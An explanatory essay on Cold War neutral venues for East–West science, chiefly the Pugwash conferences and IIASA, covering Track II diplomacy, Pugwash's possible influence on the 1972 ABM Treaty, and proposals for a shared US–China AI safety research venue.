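# Cold War neutral venues for East–West science and proposals for neutral AI research institutes

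## What were East–West scientific venues for, and what does "neutral" mean?

During the Cold War, from the late 1940s to about 1990, scientists in the American and Soviet blocs studied many of the same dangers but had almost no way to discuss them with the other side. Governments kept nuclear weapons work secret, and security services on both sides watched nuclear scientists as possible subversives.

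The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought scientists from East and West together for a few days at a time to discuss nuclear weapons in private. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which organisations from twelve countries founded in 1972 at Laxenburg near Vienna, employed Soviet and Western researchers to work together on energy, pollution and similar problems. Each was a neutral venue, meaning a place or body where rivals can work together without either side controlling it.

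The founders of East–West scientific venues had different aims. The first Pugwash participants wanted to influence governments, keep a channel open among scientists and educate the public, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018). *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide* (McDonald, 1998) traces IIASA to a White House programme of "bridge-building" towards the Soviet bloc. The programme's planners hoped that contact would either mellow Soviet power or make its eventual break-up safer.

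Hardly anyone said this in public. The American press release on IIASA's founding praised joint research and did not mention building bridges, while the *New York Times* reported that officials in Washington privately hoped such steps would liberalise the Communist states. Soviet officials joined chiefly because they were interested in Western methods of forecasting and of managing large enterprises. McDonald worked at IIASA and wrote mostly from American documents, so his evidence on the Soviet side is thinner, though he did interview the chief Soviet negotiator, Jermen Gvishiani.

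### From Castle Bravo to the end of the Cold War

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its planners expected a yield of 6 megatons (the force of 6 million tons of TNT) and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Radioactive fallout came down over inhabited islands, and the authorities evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders and 28 American servicemen. It also hit 23 fishermen aboard a Japanese boat, the *Fukuryu Maru*, 14 miles outside the area that the US Navy had marked as dangerous. The Navy had drawn that boundary to keep information from enemies and had not based it on any estimate of health risk. One of the crew died in September. Kraft and colleagues count his death among the consequences of the test, while the National Security Archive blames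 a liver disease that radiation may have made worse.

For security reasons, American specialists would not tell the doctors treating the crew what the radioactive ash contained. The Japanese in turn gave the Americans only small samples of the ash and little access to the patients. The two countries were on friendly terms, and American and Soviet scientists faced greater obstacles.

On 9 July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published an appeal that Albert Einstein and nine other scientists had signed with him. The appeal, Pugwash's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), says that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and calls on scientists to meet and assess the danger. Ten of the eleven signatories had won or would later win a Nobel prize. No Soviet scientist signed, and the only signatory from the Communist bloc was the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld.

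The timing was fairly good for an East–West meeting of scientists, because Joseph Stalin had died in 1953 and his successors allowed more contact abroad. A conference on civilian nuclear energy brought scientists from both blocs to Geneva in 1955, and McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* records a Soviet delegation at a preliminary scientists' meeting in London that August. The conference that Bertrand Russell wanted still took two years to arrange. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries, including the Soviet Union and China, met in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, on the estate of industrialist Cyrus Eaton.

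President Lyndon Johnson announced his bridge-building policy in a speech on 7 October 1966. Its measures included looser export controls on trade with the East, an air travel agreement and an exchange of weather satellite photographs. Accounts differ on whether IIASA was part of the policy from the start. In IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*, Howard Raiffa, the institute's first director, remembers the speech as a call for scientists of East and West to work together. McDonald, who had the White House papers, found that the speech's list of measures did not include an East–West institute, and that Johnson approved one only after an adviser raised it again on 30 November. The papers are the more reliable source, since Raiffa was speaking from memory 26 years later.

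In June 1967 Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in the first summit between their countries in six years. They briefly discussed the proposed institute. McDonald thinks that IIASA might have been created without Glassboro, since exploratory talks had already begun, but that the summit clearly helped. Planning for IIASA continued without visible interruption even after Soviet and allied troops entered Czechoslovakia in August 1968.

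Détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers that lasted through much of the 1970s, gave IIASA's planners their opportunity. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union concluded treaties limiting nuclear missiles and defences against them. On 3 and 4 October that year, representatives of the twelve founding organisations signed the institute's charter in London.

In 1981 and 1982, Ronald Reagan's administration replaced bridge-building with isolation and pressure. In March 1982 the White House confirmed that it was withdrawing all support from IIASA, citing martial law in Poland among other reasons. By the end of 1989, Communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, the Berlin Wall was open, and President George H. W. Bush had decided that the United States should take full part in IIASA again. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991.

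### Neutral host, neutral rules, neutral subject

The word "neutral" can mislead, because few of the people involved were neutral themselves. The 1955 Russell–Einstein Manifesto states that "most of us are not neutral in feeling", and two of its signatories added reservations to the text. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a leading figure in a Communist-led scientists' federation, wrote that any limits on national sovereignty must be agreed by all and serve all. The American geneticist Hermann Muller wrote that disarmament must mean a balanced reduction of all weapons. A neutral venue needs some feature that lets committed people from both sides take part without conceding anything by doing so, and that feature may lie in the country, the rules or the subject.

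IIASA's host country, Austria, was neutral in that it belonged to neither alliance. Soviet negotiators named this neutrality among their reasons for preferring Vienna, along with its low costs, cultural life, rarity of strikes and the tax treatment the Austrian government was offering. American planners preferred London or Paris, where they thought good researchers would be easier to recruit. A neutral host also has interests of its own. Austria was already a patron of Pugwash, which held conferences there in 1958 and 1959, and Kraft and colleagues connect that support to a government strategy of making the country a hub of international nuclear affairs.

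Pugwash depended on neutral rules more than on a neutral place, so it could meet in Canada and London, both inside the Western alliance, and in 1964 in Communist Czechoslovakia. The organisers invited scientists as individuals, not as government delegates. Discussion was private, and the conference then published a statement of its findings. Russell also insisted that the conference stay separate from existing organisations, above all the World Federation of Scientific Workers, to which Joliot-Curie belonged and which opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones.

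Neutral rules work only to the extent that people follow them, and scientists from Communist countries often came in de facto official delegations. For that reason, a political scientist writing in 1971 doubted whether Pugwash was consistently nongovernmental. Western participants also had government ties, some of which historians are still investigating.

Its neutral subject matter also protected IIASA. The founders agreed early to study peaceful questions and leave out strategic ones, an agreement McDonald judges essential. They chose systems analysis, the use of mathematical models to study large problems with many interacting parts, because capitalist and communist cities both have traffic, hospitals and dirty water. At first, the members enforced this limit on subjects strictly. When Raiffa proposed a summer exercise in 1974 on models relevant to the law of the sea negotiations, such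 as the economics of seabed mining, the governing board rejected it as too political. Twenty years later, with the Cold War over, the board readily supported research tied to negotiations on global warming.

Pugwash, by contrast, took up nuclear weapons, the most contested subject there was. Scientists who were going to argue about warheads had good reason to want privacy and personal invitations. A venue evidently does not need all three kinds of neutrality, but the cases suggest that when one is weak, it relies more on the others.

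### A conference or an institute

Pugwash was a recurring conference whose meetings generally lasted three to five days and moved to a new place each year. Attendance grew from 22 in 1957 to 175 at London in 1962 and 223 at Munich in 1977. The organisers ran the meetings on very little money, at first scheduling them alongside large scientific congresses to save on travel. Between meetings, a small committee and national groups kept up the contacts. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who served as secretary general, remarked in 1958 that meeting mattered as much as the topics discussed.

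A standing institute keeps people in one place long enough to produce something. IIASA had buildings, a library, computers and a resident staff on fixed-term contracts. The American demographer James Vaupel and the Russian mathematician Anatoli Yashin came to Laxenburg for different projects, met there in 1981, and wrote at least thirteen papers together before they left. A week's conference probably would not have led to that. According to *The Power of Systems* (Rindzeviciute 2016), until the late 1980s IIASA was one of very few permanent sites where policy scientists from both sides could work together.

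A permanent institute needs a host, a payroll and members who pay their dues every year, so a government can damage it by withholding money, as the United States did in 1982. A conference is harder for a hostile government to damage, and participants don't have to relocate. But it produces fewer tangible results, which makes its influence harder to trace.

### Track II and Track 1.5

Diplomats and scholars now call much of what Pugwash did Track Two diplomacy. According to Fraser's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2012), the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term in 1981 to distinguish unofficial contact between members of hostile nations from official diplomacy, or Track One. Track II, as writers now often spell it, means policy discussion between people from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. In Track 1.5, officials also take part, but unofficially.

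Definitions of Track II and Track 1.5 mostly agree but differ on borderline cases. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines Track II meetings as those without officials and Track 1.5 meetings as those that some officials attend in a personal capacity. Fraser reports a wider usage, in which a meeting also counts as Track 1.5 if private citizens attend under something close to government instructions. By USIP's definition, a Pugwash session made up entirely of scientists was Track II, but under the wider usage a delegation that Moscow had picked and briefed would move it towards Track 1.5. IIASA's founders were in a similar position when four of them met in London in December 1970. They called the meeting completely informal and unofficial, but each then confirmed for the record that he had authority to negotiate for his government. The institute they built fits either label less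 well, since its staff were there to do research, not to discuss policy differences.

Informal talks let people say things their governments are not ready to say. Officials can try out an idea and disown it, experts can explain why the other side behaves as it does, and the channel may stay open when official talks break down. But nothing said in informal talks binds anyone, so a participant has to carry the idea to people with power, a step practitioners call transfer. A group close enough to government to do this may lose the independence that made it useful. The standard example of a successful transfer is the 1993 agreements between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. They grew out of unofficial talks in Oslo, and official negotiators finished them.

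### The same question about artificial intelligence

Today, talk of neutral venues most often arises from the rivalry between the United States and China. The two countries have used unofficial channels before. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, describes a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons that two policy institutes ran in turn from 2004 to 2019, with serving officials from both countries taking part. Some people now want American and Chinese researchers to have a place to work together on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI).

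AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems reliable, testable and controllable, and to measure their dangers. A researcher might check whether a system will help a user make a weapon, or whether it still follows its instructions when nobody seems to be watching. The work matters most for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and private companies hold nearly all of them. A physicist in 1955 could reason about fallout from published measurements, but examining a frontier model closely requires a company's permission and a lot of expensive compute, meaning the chips and computing time needed to train, run or test a model. Export controls, the laws that restrict passing chips, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, may block both.

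Supporters of a shared venue argue that an AI accident or a criminal's misuse of a model could do harm far from the country that built it, and that any future agreement on limits would need tests whose results both governments believe. Sceptics answer that a method for making a system do what it is told also makes the system more useful, including to an army. Disagreement among experts is a further difficulty. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto said that expert opinion on the hydrogen bomb depended on knowledge, not politics, and that those who knew most were the gloomiest. AI researchers disagree widely about how grave the danger is, and greater knowledge does not reliably settle the question.

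It is also unclear whether AI safety would count as a safe subject to share. Checking that a medical program gives consistent answers looks like the work on water pollution and hospital management that IIASA's founders thought safe, but measuring how well a frontier model can break into a computer network looks much more like the strategic matters they agreed to leave out.

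## How did the Pugwash conferences work?

The Pugwash organisers often improvised, even in choosing the venue that gave the conferences their name. Bertrand Russell and his colleagues had planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, straight after the Indian Science Congress. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru was keen, but the Suez Crisis of autumn 1956 made travel uncertain.

According to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020), two rich men each offered to pay for the conference on condition that he chose the place. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis wanted Monte Carlo, and Cyrus Eaton, whose money came from steel, coal and railways, wanted his own lodge at Pugwash. The organisers turned both down, but after the Suez crisis they went back to Eaton and accepted, insisting that he keep the conference strictly apart from his other activities. He did not, and within about three years the committee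 had broken with him.

### Inside a meeting

Eaton had been holding summer retreats for scholars at the lodge since 1955, and the scientists adopted much of the format: closed sessions, shared meals and long hours outdoors. The official count of 22 participants in 1957 left out the Australian physicist Eric Burhop, a senior figure in the Communist-led World Federation of Scientific Workers. He agreed with Russell and Joseph Rotblat to stay off the list so that the meeting would look less left-wing.

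British Pugwash, the organisation's UK arm, describes the meetings as mainly "off the record". The rule kept the press out, but the meetings still produced long written records. At the second conference, at Lac-Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, Eaton's assistant Betty Royon and a young British radiobiologist, Patricia Lindop, worked nights on a record of nearly 1,000 pages so that participants could read each day's sessions the next morning. After each conference, Royon's staff sent the proceedings, usually several hundred pages long, to past participants and heads of government. So participants could try out an idea without seeing it in the newspapers, but they had to assume that officials at home would learn roughly what the meeting had discussed.

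The private sessions could still be heated. At Baden, near Vienna, in 1959, Americans and Soviets traded accusations over the stalled test-ban talks in Geneva. Rotblat later attributed the mistrust partly to the two countries' different ways of handling reports of official negotiations. From 1964 the organisers added study groups, and by the late 1960s they had settled on one annual conference and several smaller meetings on particular themes. In *Dialogue Across Divides*, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) credit much of the method's success to the walks and free time between sessions. Both are insiders (Christiansen works in the Pugwash secretariat and Simonen has sat on its council), and their claim is hard to test.

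The third conference met at Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958 and produced the Vienna Declaration, which the Austrian scientist Engelbert Broda later described as the movement's credo. Its seven sections cover the need to end war, the requirements for ending the arms race, the likely results of a world war, the hazards of bomb tests, scientific cooperation, peaceful technology and the responsibilities of scientists. The participants agreed that arms reduction would have to wait until the two sides trusted each other. Their position differed from that of the Soviet government, which was calling for complete disarmament.

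### The committee and its secretary

At the end of the 1957 meeting the participants set up a Continuing Committee of five to arrange further conferences. The committee chose the places, the topics and the guests, and nobody could attend without an invitation. Kraft and colleagues record how the seats changed:

| From | Britain | United States | Soviet Union | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
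| 1957 | 3 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1958 | 3 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 1962 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 from Eastern Europe, 1 from Western Europe, 1 from India or Japan |

Formally, the Western alliance always had more seats than the Soviet bloc. Soviet scientists tolerated this, perhaps because the British members were at odds with their own government. Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell all opposed British nuclear policy, and officials in London distrusted them. Votes probably mattered less than attendance, since an East–West conference could not take place without Soviet scientists.

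The committee met two or three times a year, mostly in London, at first because Russell was old and frail and later because Rotblat worked there. The Polish-born Rotblat had left the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, on grounds of conscience and had then studied the health effects of fallout in Britain. He became secretary in 1957 and secretary general in 1959, and stayed until 1973. He held the only permanent seat on the committee while the other members rotated, so its contacts and correspondence ran through him for sixteen years.

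In 1958 the committee also called on participants to form national groups. Ten existed by 1962, and twelve more had formed by 1967. They helped raise money, followed nuclear developments at home and reported to London, and national academies of sciences often housed them. The groups also made it easier for a government to control who took part, as scientists in Czechoslovakia found.

### Who paid, and how it looked

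Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. For the third, in Austria, about a dozen donors provided $24,000 for American participants' travel, including $10,000 from Eaton. His office also did most of the administration, and in 1958 it posted a questionnaire about the Vienna Declaration to 35,000 scientists around the world. In a March 1959 letter to colleagues, the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) said that his support had made the first conferences possible and stressed its efforts to balance the participants politically and nationally.

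By then Eaton was making that balance less credible, at least in the United States. He advertised his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, compared the FBI to the Gestapo on television, and spoke of the scientists' meetings as though they were part of his own retreats, which were also called Pugwash. He insisted on giving one of the closing speeches in Vienna, and in 1959 he pressed the committee to endorse Khrushchev's proposal for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, an American committee member who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, replied that Pugwash could bring all scientists together only if it avoided statements that seemed to favour one side. The Ford Foundation, a large American charity, then declined to fund a planned conference, partly because Pugwash looked too political and partly because Eaton already seemed to be paying for it.

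The break with Eaton came in September 1960, after a news agency quoted him as saying that "his" next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not let Chinese physicists into the United States. The three American committee members, Rabinowitch, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor had any say in their content, and that from then on he could come only as a guest. They also gave a different reason for choosing Moscow: every earlier conference had taken place in the West.

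The Soviet members thought all this excessive and wanted to speak to Eaton privately instead. Dmitri Skobeltsyn remarked that the leaders weren't entirely truthful either when they presented Pugwash as a conference of scientists, and the 22 participants of 1957 had indeed included a Harvard law professor. Sachse traces the quarrel to American domestic politics. The American members feared for their reputations at home during a presidential campaign, whereas Eaton was respected in Moscow. His patronage therefore made Pugwash look partisan to Americans but welcoming to the Soviets, and the committee had to decide whose opinion mattered more.

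Independence from Eaton had a practical drawback. The organisers ran the Baden conference without his money or staff, and Rotblat judged it less effective than the earlier ones, probably because of poor organisation.

Money from neutral Austria looked better, but accounts differ on its source. Kraft and colleagues say that the private Theodor Körner Foundation, named after a late Austrian president, largely paid for the 1958 and 1959 conferences. Sachse says that public funds made the 1958 meeting possible. Broda recalled support from both the foundation and the government, so each account is probably partly right.

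Hosting Pugwash fitted the Austrian government's strategy of making the country a nuclear hub. Austria had recently declared itself neutral, and Vienna had just become the headquarters of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the new United Nations body for civilian nuclear energy. The IAEA held its general conference there in September 1958, the same month as the Pugwash meeting. President Adolf Schärf spoke at Pugwash's closing session, and the Socialist politician Bruno Kreisky helped the organisers from the start. The physicist Hans Thirring, who had good contacts among the Socialists, was important in raising the public money.

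Pugwash still had a political label despite its neutral hosts. IAEA officials saw it as a left-leaning opposition group and kept their distance, according to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of recent Pugwash research.

During the 1960s, host countries' academies of sciences became the usual funders of the conferences. Exceptions included the conference on science in developing countries that opened in Addis Ababa in December 1965, for which Pugwash (1965) announced the Haile Selassie I Foundation as sponsor. Academy funding spread the cost across both blocs, so no single patron could influence the whole enterprise, and it gave the conferences some prestige. But the academies also acted as go-betweens for scientists and governments on Pugwash matters, in West Germany as well as in China and Czechoslovakia. Private donors continued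 to help. Most asked for anonymity, which spared Pugwash another patron like Eaton but left outsiders unable to check who was paying.

### How free were the participants?

Rotblat said that participants represented only themselves. Christiansen and Simonen call the idea that science lets people set aside national loyalty a "convenient fiction", though one that gave scientists on both sides a reason to meet.

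Soviet authorities decided which scientists from the Eastern bloc could attend the Pugwash conferences and whether the topics were suitable. In Czechoslovakia, the Soviets worked through the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed campaigning body. Czechoslovak officials vetted participants for political reliability, gave them instructions before they left and questioned them when they got back. Some of those scientists still valued Pugwash as a rare chance to influence international policy informally.

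After the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, the Czechoslovak Pugwash group begged the Continuing Committee not to discuss the invasion at a meeting the next year. The committee refused, and Czechoslovak participation ended bitterly. The refusal is evidence against the idea that the Soviet government ran Pugwash, but it hurt the Czechoslovak members, who had the least freedom to choose.

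Some Western participants were not independent of their governments either. At times the American delegates kept in close touch with the White House, partly because it made them more credible to foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s the State Department barred some government advisers on arms control from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists under Pugwash's name. The West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, trusted the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker to represent his country's interests at Pugwash. The historian John Krige, one of the reviewers in the 2019 forum, thought nobody needed to brief Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, because he would put forward Washington's thinking of his own accord. Krige's comparison somewhat plays down the difference between a scientist who shares his government's outlook and one whose government punishes him for departing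 from it.

Intelligence gathering at Pugwash is harder to establish. Krige has argued that it played a part in exchanges under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to promote civilian nuclear energy. Kraft and colleagues ask whether it also played a part in Western scientists' involvement in Pugwash, but they don't name a case.

American critics charged that Pugwash served Soviet foreign policy. A US Senate subcommittee published a staff study to this effect in 1961, though it focused more on Eaton and Russell than on the scientists. Some Soviet hardliners charged instead that Pugwash served Western imperialism. Criticism from both sides doesn't prove that Pugwash was neutral, and the American critics were right that Soviet officials chose the Soviet participants for a purpose. The Soviet government and its allies certainly tried to influence Western debates about peace and arms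 control, but Kraft and colleagues find the effect on policy far from clear.

Soviet officials seem to have had much more control over who spoke for the East than over where the discussion went. Soviet participants did not at first accept deterrence, the idea that each side is safer if both can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Their American colleagues worked hard to persuade them, and by the 1960s both delegations took deterrence as their starting point. The objections came from the Japanese group, some of whose members thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war betrayed the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. American policy drew sharp criticism at Venice in 1965 and Sopot, Poland, in 1966, but over the Vietnam War, which many people in the West also opposed.

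### China joins and leaves

Eaton had helped bring China to the first conference. A Chinese academic, Chien Juan-Sheng, had attended his retreat in 1956, and Eaton's public sympathy for China seems to have helped Beijing think well of the scientists' meetings. According to the historian Gordon Barrett, the Communist Party chose its delegates more for their political suitability than for their knowledge of the subject. The best known was Zhou Peiyuan. Officials told the delegates what position to take and debriefed them afterwards.

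Chinese participation ended in 1964, the year of the country's first nuclear test. Barrett thinks the government had been using Pugwash to improve its image abroad and hide its plans for a bomb, and could not keep up the pretence after the test. Krige objects that American, Soviet and British scientists came from countries that already had the bomb, and that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were deceived. The objection is partly fair, since Pugwash's rules did not require China to leave, but a government that had sent scientists to argue against nuclear weapons might well have found the next conference awkward. China's relations with the Soviet Union were also getting worse, and Barrett argues that they did much to shape its participation throughout.

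Personal links were harder to break, and *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) includes a chapter by Barrett on the lasting ties between Zhou and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin, one of the scientists who guided British Pugwash. Contact later resumed. A school on disarmament that Italian Pugwash members founded in 1966 has since held many seminars in China, and in recent years a Chinese senior colonel, Zhou Bo, has spoken to British Pugwash about China's approach to disarmament.

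### Pugwash today

Pugwash and Rotblat shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. From 2002 a new secretary general, the Italian physicist Paolo Cotta-Ramusino, focused Pugwash on regional conflicts where nuclear weapons were a danger, including those over Kashmir and Iran. Some veterans felt he was neglecting arms control between the great powers. Governments still take an interest in who attends. The Pakistani physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy told Christiansen and Simonen that the head of his country's atomic energy commission had once urged him to go, mainly because the Indians were already there.

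By 2025 Pugwash had held close to 500 meetings. As of 2026, it still has no formal membership and invites people in their personal capacities. Its statement of purpose focuses on war and on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and does not mention AI. Its work on AI seems to be small. The British student branch held a conference on AI's implications for peace and security at King's College London in January 2024, and British Pugwash published articles from it.

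## Did Pugwash change what governments did?

In September 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who headed the Soviet Pugwash group, wrote a report on the conferences' first fifteen years for the governing board of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He listed six international agreements that he thought had grown out of Pugwash proposals, including treaties on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. Evangelista (2023) found the report in the Academy's archive in Moscow and reproduces the list in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*. Millionshchikov was also trying to secure continued state support for Pugwash, as Evangelista and colleagues point out, so he had good reason to exaggerate its influence.

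The best-documented case on his list is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 along with an agreement on offensive missiles. It allowed each country two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, one around its capital and one around a launch site for intercontinental missiles. In 1974 the two countries cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

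For Pugwash to have made a difference to the treaty, American scientists had to believe that missile defences were dangerous and persuade Soviet colleagues of this through Pugwash or contacts that grew out of it. Those colleagues then had to get the argument to Soviet leaders, who had to accept limits at least partly because of it. The evidence gets weaker at each step.

### Why a defence could make war more likely

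American critics of missile defense thought that a system built only to shoot down missiles would still speed up the arms race and make a crisis more dangerous.

Suppose two rival countries each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, with 800 on land, where the enemy can find them, and 200 on submarines, where it cannot. Suppose also that each arriving warhead can destroy one enemy warhead on land. If either country strikes first, it can destroy the other's 800 land-based warheads, but the other will fire its 200 submarine warheads at the attacker's cities, so neither has much reason to strike first.

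Now suppose each country has 200 interceptors, each able to stop one warhead. The attacker fires all 1,000 of its warheads. Interceptors stop 200 of them, and the remaining 800 destroy the victim's land-based warheads. The victim fires back its last 200, and the attacker's interceptors stop them all. On paper, the country that strikes first escapes unharmed. Both governments can work this out, and each knows that the other can, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first.

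The threatened country can restore its ability to hit back by sending 200 more warheads to sea. After an attack it would have 400 left, and 200 would get through. The other country would then have paid for a defense that no longer protects it. If it built more interceptors, critics expected its rival to build more warheads, because that would be the simplest and cheapest response.

Real interceptors were never this reliable, but military planners hesitate to assume that an enemy's weapons will fail. The American physicist von Hippel (2025) reports in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that the Soviet Union began putting interceptors around Moscow in 1962 and 1963 and eventually built 64. The United States responded by developing missiles that carried several warheads each, which added thousands of warheads to its forces. The Americans may have had other reasons for wanting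 them, and presumably they also feared that the Moscow system would grow.

The argument about crises appeals only to someone who thinks safety comes from being able to retaliate. In the early 1960s the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. Officers with that plan would have seen a missile defense that weakened American retaliation as an advantage.

### Persuading the Soviet scientists

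There is little doubt that the American scientists were concerned about missile defence, and they had developed those concerns at home, not at Pugwash. Several of them belonged to an arms control seminar that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran around 1960. Evangelista lists the economist Thomas Schelling, Jerome Wiesner and the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty among its participants. At Pugwash they were trying to persuade the other side of an argument they already accepted.

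In a filmed recollection for Web of Stories, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann described one attempt to influence governments. He, Carl Kaysen and Jack Ruina wrote a paper on the dangers of putting missile defences around big cities. Kaysen had just been deputy to the president's national security adviser, and Ruina ran, or had recently run, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. As a courtesy, they presented the paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it to everyone else.

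The clearest evidence that anyone changed his mind concerns Millionshchikov. Sources on his views vary, but in January 1964 he seems to have been deeply sceptical of the American argument. Later that year, after more informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic. Two Americans who met him before and after the change thought the meetings had caused it. They had some interest in thinking so, but they were also in a position to know. At least one other important Soviet participant began as a sceptic, and Millionshchikov was probably not the only one to change his mind, though few Soviet scientists recorded their views.

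Much of the persuading took place outside the annual conferences. According to Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, participants at the 1960 Moscow conference proposed a small group of Americans and Soviets to work on arms control in more detail. Kubbig thinks the conferences needed a smaller and more effective group alongside them. Doty led the American side of the resulting Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group from 1962 until the project ended in 1975, and Millionshchikov was at one time his Soviet co-chairman. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the physicist Richard Garwin recalls that the group met in the offices of the Soviet Academy's governing board, among other places.

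The Study Group was confidential and much smaller than a conference, so a Soviet scientist who was unconvinced one year could hear the argument again the next. Evangelista's evidence suggests that this extra contact was crucial. Part of the credit belongs to the Study Group and to private meetings, although few of the participants would have known one another without Pugwash. The political scientist Emanuel Adler called Pugwash a "switchboard" for making and keeping up such connections.

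Soviet scientists could have learned the argument against missile defence without meeting anyone. American journals discussed it openly, and Soviet analysts followed American debates. Some Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash turned against missile defence after reading American writing and thinking about the technology for themselves. Evangelista regards the scientists among them as unusually independent critics of Soviet policy. But most American articles argued from American interests, so a Soviet scientist who read that missile defences were bad for the United States might well have concluded that his own country should build some. At Pugwash, people he had come to trust could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union too, and answer his objections.

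Meeting the Americans probably changed minds that reading alone would not have, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that minds changed. Other channels existed by the end of the decade. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's Unofficial Arms Control Advisers* describes a letter in which a committee of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists, who drafted the reply, had gone to Moscow five times in those years to argue for a treaty. The late 1960s date fits slow persuasion better than a single conversion in 1964.

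### Getting the argument to the leaders

The Soviet scientists were well placed to pass the argument on. Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, the introduction to their collection, that Alexander Topchiev and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, who sat on the Pugwash committee, belonged to the Soviet elite and had direct links to the Kremlin. Their Western colleagues Joseph Rotblat and Eugene Rabinowitch were political outsiders in London and Washington. In *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (1994), an interview published by Russian Peace and Democracy, Rotblat called Millionshchikov "a very powerful figure" and said that the Academy was partly responsible for military development.

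Access did not guarantee influence, though. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and was then an insider, pleaded with Nikita Khrushchev to hold fewer high-yield tests. Khrushchev ignored him, which von Hippel says is why Sakharov became a dissident.

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader from 1964, Prime Minister Aleksei Kosygin and members of the government's commission on arms control made the decisions that led to the missile defence treaty. Pugwash participants had personal or institutional ties to this small group, and some worked under senior scientists whom the leaders respected. The government also followed the Pugwash discussions. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on missile defence while a Soviet military official opposed them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting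 of the Study Group. Evangelista adds that one Soviet participant was a KGB agent who could have reported directly to the top leaders.

Almost no record survives of a scientist putting the case to a leader. This does not count heavily against the theory, because Soviet policy-making was secret and historians know very little about what advice the leaders received on arms control from anyone. But it means the theory rests on the fact that scientists who held the view could reach the leaders at about the time the leaders began to talk in the same terms.

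Several writers are more confident than this. Kubbig credits Pugwash and the Study Group with a "radical change" in the Moscow leadership's position. Von Hippel says simply that the Soviet scientists convinced their leaders. Spencer reports in *The impact of Pugwash* that Rotblat spoke of the influence of Millionshchikov and the physicist Lev Artsimovich on Soviet policy. Rotblat's opinion deserves some weight because he knew both men, but he had run Pugwash for sixteen years and was not present when the Soviet leaders decided.

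### Would the leaders have agreed anyway?

The Soviet government took up the American argument in public and in private talks with the Americans. Somebody must have explained it to the leaders, but they may not have believed it. They might have repeated it as an easy way to tell Washington that they were ready to negotiate. They could also have learned it from American officials, who were making the same case before and during the official talks.

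The leaders had other reasons to want a treaty. The two countries' nuclear forces were becoming roughly equal, and the arms race was expensive, especially for the Soviet Union. Evangelista also mentions a genuine fear of nuclear war that drew on memories of the Second World War. Brezhnev and Kosygin were eager for an arms control success. The main rival explanation is that their technical advisers had by then told them missile defence would not work. In that case, they gave up almost nothing by signing a treaty and would have done so without Pugwash's help.

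Evangelista thinks many people in Moscow were still too optimistic about the technology. If he is right, the wish for an agreement cannot by itself explain the treaty, because leaders who expected a working shield would hardly have given it up for better relations. The scientists' argument would then have been close to decisive.

The disagreement depends on whether Soviet leaders believed, around 1970, that missile defence would ever work. The available evidence does not settle this, but it somewhat favours the rival explanation, because existing Soviet projects had gone badly and internal assessments had judged the technology unviable. It seems fair to treat the two explanations as about equally likely, or to lean slightly against Pugwash.

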